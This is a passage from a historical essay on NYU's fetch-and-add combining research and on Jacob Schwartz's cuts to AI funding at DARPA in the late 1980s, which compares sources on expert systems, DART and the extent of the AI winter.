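These simulation results make a respectable case for combining in programs that read much more often than they write. But Freudenthal and Gottlieb had not worked out how much their best-performing switches would slow the clock, and they write that no commercial system had ever combined fetch-and-adds.

### Where the ideas went

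Fetch-and-add was adopted much more widely than the network designed for it. By 1992 Gottlieb could list the Cray C90 supercomputer, the Thinking Machines CM-5 and Intel's 80486 processor as supporting it. Intel's earlier 80386 returned only the sign of the result, but the group found that many of its algorithms could work with just the sign.

It is hard to say how much of this came from NYU. Gottlieb describes the CM-5 as bearing "a strong resemblance" to NYU's early work. One of its networks could combine data, but only when the processors acted in step, which may be why he and Freudenthal did not count it later. Schwartz had consulted for Thinking Machines some years before the CM-5, so he could have passed the idea on, but there is no evidence that he did. Gottlieb had only rumours that Cray had considered combining for the C90 and decided that 16 processors were just too few to need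 it. The best-supported case of borrowing on his list is a modest one, in which a company called Spider Software put NYU's coordination algorithms into a networking package.

In *Aggregating Funnels for Faster Fetch&Add and Queues*, Roh, Fatourou and colleagues (2024) report that fetch-and-add is now widely available in processors and credit Gottlieb and Kruskal with introducing it. This establishes the operation's origin in the research literature, but not where each chip designer found it. Hot spots remain a problem, because many threads (strands of a program running at the same time) slow one another down when they add to one counter. Roh and colleagues address this by combining in software.

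Suppose the main counter holds 100 and three threads must add 5, 3 and 2. They first add their numbers to a side counter that starts at 0, and get back 0, 5 and 8. The thread that received 0 reads the total, 10, adds it to the main counter in a single operation, and receives 100. The other two add their side-counter results to 100 and get 105 and 108. An Ultracomputer switch would have sent back the same numbers, but here the processor's ordinary fetch-and-add does the merging and the network needs no adders.

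In Roh and colleagues' experiments, the new method began to beat plain hardware fetch-and-add at about 30 threads and was up to four times faster with many more. With few threads, the extra step isn't worth it. They also used the method to replace the two counters in LCRQ, the fastest queue of its kind, which made the queue up to two and a half times faster. LCRQ hands out slots from its counters much as NYU's queue did, but Roh and colleagues trace it to the idea of an infinitely long row of slots rather than to NYU, so the similarity may not be due to NYU's influence.

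## How Schwartz cut AI research at DARPA

Schwartz believed that machine intelligence was possible but that researchers were nowhere near it. He thought computers were still too slow for the algorithms it would need, and that the field lacked basic ideas. Money could pay for faster computers, but he doubted that it would produce the missing ideas on a schedule, as Strategic Computing's planners assumed it would.

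He liked to explain this with comparisons. The emperors of China could hire the best doctors in the world, he said, and their children still died of diseases that nobody understood. He also compared pursuing machine intelligence with the methods of the 1980s to trying to reach the moon by rowing, since people can get to the moon, but not by adding more rowers.

Schwartz compared funding research to swimming or surfing. A swimmer picks a destination and struggles towards it whatever the current, while a surfer waits for a wave and rides it. DARPA had been swimming towards machine intelligence, and Schwartz thought its budget was too small for that. Just before he took the job, a senior IBM official told him that the company had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. Strategic Computing was spending about that much in a decade. Schwartz wanted to put DARPA's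 money into fields that were already advancing, and in the late 1980s he thought that meant parallel computing.

Roland and Shiman took these remarks from an interview with Schwartz in December 1994, five years after he left the agency. Much of their account of his time there relies on such interviews. By 1994 he knew how the programme had turned out, so his 1987 article "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", written for an encyclopedia of AI, is better evidence of what he thought when he took office.

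In that article he argued that AI had not yet found any "unifying principles of self organization", and that its working programs were separate inventions, each suited to its own job. He thought expert systems succeeded by narrowing the problem and by clever programming. He concluded that researchers might have to build many specialised systems, each imitating one kind of reasoning. If he was right, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp had little chance of building the general-purpose tools that DARPA was paying them for.

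He later added that the existing algorithms did not scale, meaning they worked on small problems but failed on large ones. If a program plans by trying every sequence of actions, with ten choices at each step, it must try 100,000 sequences for a five-step plan and 10 billion for a ten-step plan. A computer 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. This helps explain how Schwartz could be enthusiastic about faster machines and still expect little from AI.

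Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who pioneered expert systems and helped to found both companies, thought by contrast that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional (Thomas Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). The best-known expert system was XCON, which configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers. DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems.

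Schwartz could have accepted all of this. He complained that researchers learned little from a program for configuring computers about how to build a program for a different job. This is a weak reason not to buy an expert system, but a much stronger reason not to fund a generic one.

### What lost money and what gained it

Schwartz treated basic research and Strategic Computing as a single budget, which made it easier to move funds between them. The table shows the main changes.

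| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All AI and robotics at ISTO | $47 million (1987) | Under $31 million (1989) |
| Basic AI research | About $35 million (1988) | $21.8 million (1989) |
| Expert systems | $5.2 million (1988) | $3 million (1990) |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Active | Ended |
| Speech recognition | Active | Increased |
| NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle | Active | Increased |
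| Neural modelling and machine learning | No separate programmes | Started |
| Development of parallel machines | About $20 million a year | About $20 million a year |
| Strategic Computing as a whole | $132 million (1988) | Under $100 million (1990) |

Funding for AI and robotics fell by about a third in two years, and funding for expert systems fell by about two fifths. Roland and Shiman took the totals for AI and robotics from internal programme reviews and warn that they are projections, because nobody knows exactly what the office spent. The peak funding for Strategic Computing is also uncertain, since DARPA's own annual report gave $115 million for 1988.

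Schwartz cut total AI funding but favoured some kinds of AI over others. He gave more to speech researchers, who were developing standard tests to measure progress. Neural modelling drew on the revival of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Schwartz had become interested in neural networks and published an article about them in 1988. The machine-learning programme also covered them, along with case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. He also started a programme in computational logic, partly to develop benchmarks for other branches of AI.

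The most visible loss was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving vehicle for the Army. Brachman, Gunning and Burke, in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), report that it made its first cross-country trip guided by its own sensors in August 1987. In trials over the following year, it steered around isolated obstacles for several kilometres, reached 5 kilometres an hour and completed about 75 percent of its test runs. They say DARPA cancelled its funding in 1988, while Haigh says the agency abandoned the project at the end of 1987. Both dates may be right if the money ran out some months after the decision.

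The vehicle was therefore making progress when DARPA cancelled it, though it was still far from military use. Some of the research continued on NavLab, which had been driving slowly around a Pittsburgh park. Schwartz raised NavLab's budget partly because of the prestige of Takeo Kanade, the Carnegie Mellon professor associated with it.

Some damage to AI in these years had other causes. The Pilot's Associate, the Air Force's electronic assistant, had a successful demonstration in March 1988. Soon afterwards, DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and build something that could go into an existing aircraft. Roland and Shiman attribute this order to political pressure on DARPA for usable prototypes. The engineers switched to more conservative technology, and no such assistant had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

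### Fifteen minutes to justify a grant

AI researchers remembered Schwartz's manner as well as his cuts. Before he visited Carnegie Mellon, he asked its researchers to show what they had achieved in three years of Strategic Computing funding. They prepared figures on speech recognition, autonomous navigation and language processing. Allen Newell and Raj Reddy, two of the field's most distinguished researchers, led the half-hour briefing. At the end Schwartz told them he saw no improvement at all, because he "didn't see any new ideas".

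Schwartz was looking for principles rather than the performance measurements the researchers had made. In a 1994 interview with Roland and Shiman about the visit, Jaime Carbonell recalled the feeling that the group would have failed whatever it showed. Yet Schwartz later gave more money to speech recognition and NavLab, both of which he had heard about during the visit, so his bad review evidently didn't determine the budget.

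The expert-system companies fared worse. On his first trip to the West Coast as director, Schwartz took over a large dining hall in the hotel where DARPA's contractors were meeting. He sat at one end with Robert Simpson, the Air Force officer who now managed the expert-systems programme. The head of each project stood alone at the other end and had at most 15 minutes to justify its funding. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, called this "Kafkaesque" and was sure Schwartz had come to kill the programmes.

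Schwartz let the contracts continue but told both companies to expect no further support for their tools. The companies would not get all the money they needed to finish, and had to deliver what they could by the end of fiscal 1990. Fikes left for Stanford in October 1987, looking for more stable funding.

Feigenbaum remembered Schwartz more kindly. He told Roland and Shiman that Schwartz had treated him fairly, and the two stayed on friendly terms. His testimony is some evidence of Schwartz's fairness, because Schwartz disliked Feigenbaum's approach to AI more than any other. But Feigenbaum was an eminent professor, and Schwartz may have been gentler with him than with a contractor whose project depended on the meeting.

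Neither company produced the general tool. Teknowledge's system, ABE, was meant to connect different kinds of reasoning programs on any computer. It arrived late and fell short of its design, although engineers used it to model the Pilot's Associate. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who directed the work, concluded that for the time being developers would have to supply the intelligence needed to connect the parts. IntelliCorp's researchers improved separate parts of the company's existing product but never got them to work together. Both companies went back to building custom systems.

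These results fit Schwartz's diagnosis, but they are an imperfect test because he had also cut the companies' funding and his arrival helped drive out one of the project leaders. Other evidence suggests the goal was already shrinking. The 1983 plan called for systems with 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules per second. By 1987 Hayes-Roth was describing a target of 10,000 rules or more, and in 1992 he made no prediction about speed.

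### Simpson's defence and Fields's change of mind

In November 1987 Simpson and his fellow manager Allen Sears called Reddy, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, because they quickly needed help answering questions from DARPA's leaders. The leaders wanted to know what AI had achieved, how to measure its progress and what breakthroughs to expect in the next decade.

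Simpson listed more than 80 AI systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage. He argued that AI had produced far more than its cost would suggest, and that the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of research. With this list he rebutted the charge that AI was useless, but it did little to address Schwartz's doubt that dozens of separate successes would add up to a general method.

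Schwartz's superior, Craig Fields, supported the cuts. Fields had recruited Schwartz and, as deputy director for research, at first pressed him to cut more from AI and the military applications.

Fields and Schwartz later disagreed over Strategic Computing. Schwartz had been content to let it dissolve, but Fields, who became director of DARPA in May 1989, insisted on keeping it as a separate programme. He also made Schwartz put Squires, the architectures manager, in charge of it. Simpson eventually persuaded Fields to restore much of the basic AI funding for 1991. By then Schwartz had left. The deepest cuts to basic research seem to have lasted about two years.

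### Whether he favoured his own field

Schwartz had an obvious interest in parallel computing, through the Ultracomputer and his consulting for Thinking Machines. As director he moved money from AI and the applications into special-purpose chips, software for parallel machines and network access to them. Between 1987 and late 1989 DARPA also placed at least 16 of Thinking Machines' new CM-2 computers with various organisations, although the Navy and the missile-defence programme paid for some.

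Other evidence makes simple favouritism less likely. Funding to develop parallel machines hardly changed. In August 1988 Squires estimated that his programme needed $32 million, including $10 million to buy machines for researchers. Schwartz could find only $5 million for such purchases in 1989, half as much as the year before. Squires had also begun to steer money towards hardware before Schwartz took over. Under Amarel, he had used a call for proposals intended for software to launch a second generation of machines.

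NYU doesn't appear to have gained much either. DARPA helped pay for RP3, but Gottlieb never got his 256-processor machine. The budget that Schwartz cut by a third included robotics, another of his own fields.

Schwartz's experience probably shaped his judgment. He knew from his own work that parallel computing was advancing, and found it easy to believe that DARPA should back it. But there is no good evidence that he steered money to his friends.

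### High-performance computing and DART

A month after Schwartz arrived, Squires proposed a programme to build computers that could carry out a trillion operations per second. He designed it much like Strategic Computing, but aimed it at scientific and engineering calculations instead of machine intelligence. Schwartz supported it enthusiastically. In September 1989, the month he left, the White House science office published a similar plan for the whole government. The office requested $151 million in new money for the first year, rising to nearly $600 million by the fifth. The plan's "grand challenges" included predicting the weather and designing drugs and semiconductors.

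An unpublished 1989 DARPA plan moved machine intelligence from its own level of the Strategic Computing pyramid into the general category of software. Strategic Computing disappeared from the agency's budget in 1993. Squires had hoped for his trillion-operation machine by the early 1990s, but Intel and Sandia National Laboratory did not reach that speed until late 1996, when they linked 7,264 Pentium processors.

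The money that Schwartz added for speech recognition produced results. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon's system recognised 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, but took ten seconds to process one second of speech. By the end of Strategic Computing, systems met the target set in 1983 of recognising 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives DARPA's annual evaluations much of the credit for spreading the best methods, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches that researchers tried.

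Expert systems also had a notable success in a project that started after Schwartz left. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, helped military staff plan the movement of troops and equipment. Planners had to choose ships and aircraft, decide how to load and route them, and predict where delays would occur, and they had done most of this by hand. In 1990 the US military used DART to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

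Fikes and Garvey write in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020) that DART reduced the time needed to check whether a deployment plan was feasible from four days to a few hours. Some accounts claim that DART repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. Fikes, who had faced Schwartz across the dining hall, had good reason to emphasize DART's success, but he and Garvey mention only "significant savings" and give no figure.

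DART shows that expert systems were worth more to the military than Schwartz's budget implied. But it doesn't refute his theory, because DART was a specialised program, the kind he had expected to work.

### How deep the winter was

DARPA was the largest source of federal money for AI, but other agencies increased their funding as DARPA began to cut back. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million. Total federal spending on basic AI research therefore stayed almost the same, at about $86 million.

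With applied research included, the federal total rose from $257 million to $274 million. These figures overstate AI funding, because the table appears to count all of Strategic Computing, including its chips and parallel computers. The programme adds $115 million to the 1988 total, the same amount DARPA's annual report gave for the whole programme. Without Strategic Computing, the total fell slightly, from $165 million to $159 million.

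The figures end in 1988, before most of Schwartz's cuts took effect, so they can't show whether other agencies made up for those cuts too. DARPA's support for basic research shrank again after he left. Its information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But DARPA also funded AI under other headings, including an applied programme in intelligent systems and software that received roughly $60 million in 1995.

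Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two major winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. According to its chronology, Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. This overstates the cuts, because Schwartz started new AI programmes.

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s and that the real one was a two-decade slump that began in the late 1980s. Brachman, Gunning and Burke, by contrast, call the 1970s AI's "first and worst" funding winter. They describe the later one as milder because research money did not disappear, even though DARPA gave up on grand, integrated systems. In a 2018 essay in Technology's Stories, Garvey also takes the older view that a bust has followed every AI boom.

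This disagreement arises partly because Haigh relies on public discussion of AI, the fate of AI companies and the field's growth in universities, while Brachman and his co-authors concentrate on DARPA's projects, some of which they helped to run. In *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM, Haigh agrees that universities suffered less than companies. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers, but he found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers.

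He also reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. The decline started before Schwartz took office and continued for a decade after he left, so his cuts can explain at most part of it.

Haigh thinks AI became more varied after the dominant approach lost its prestige. Researchers turned to probability, to robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, and to neural networks, which had almost vanished from AI textbooks. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) attributes the current AI boom mostly to large language models, which are neural networks trained on thousands of processors working in parallel.
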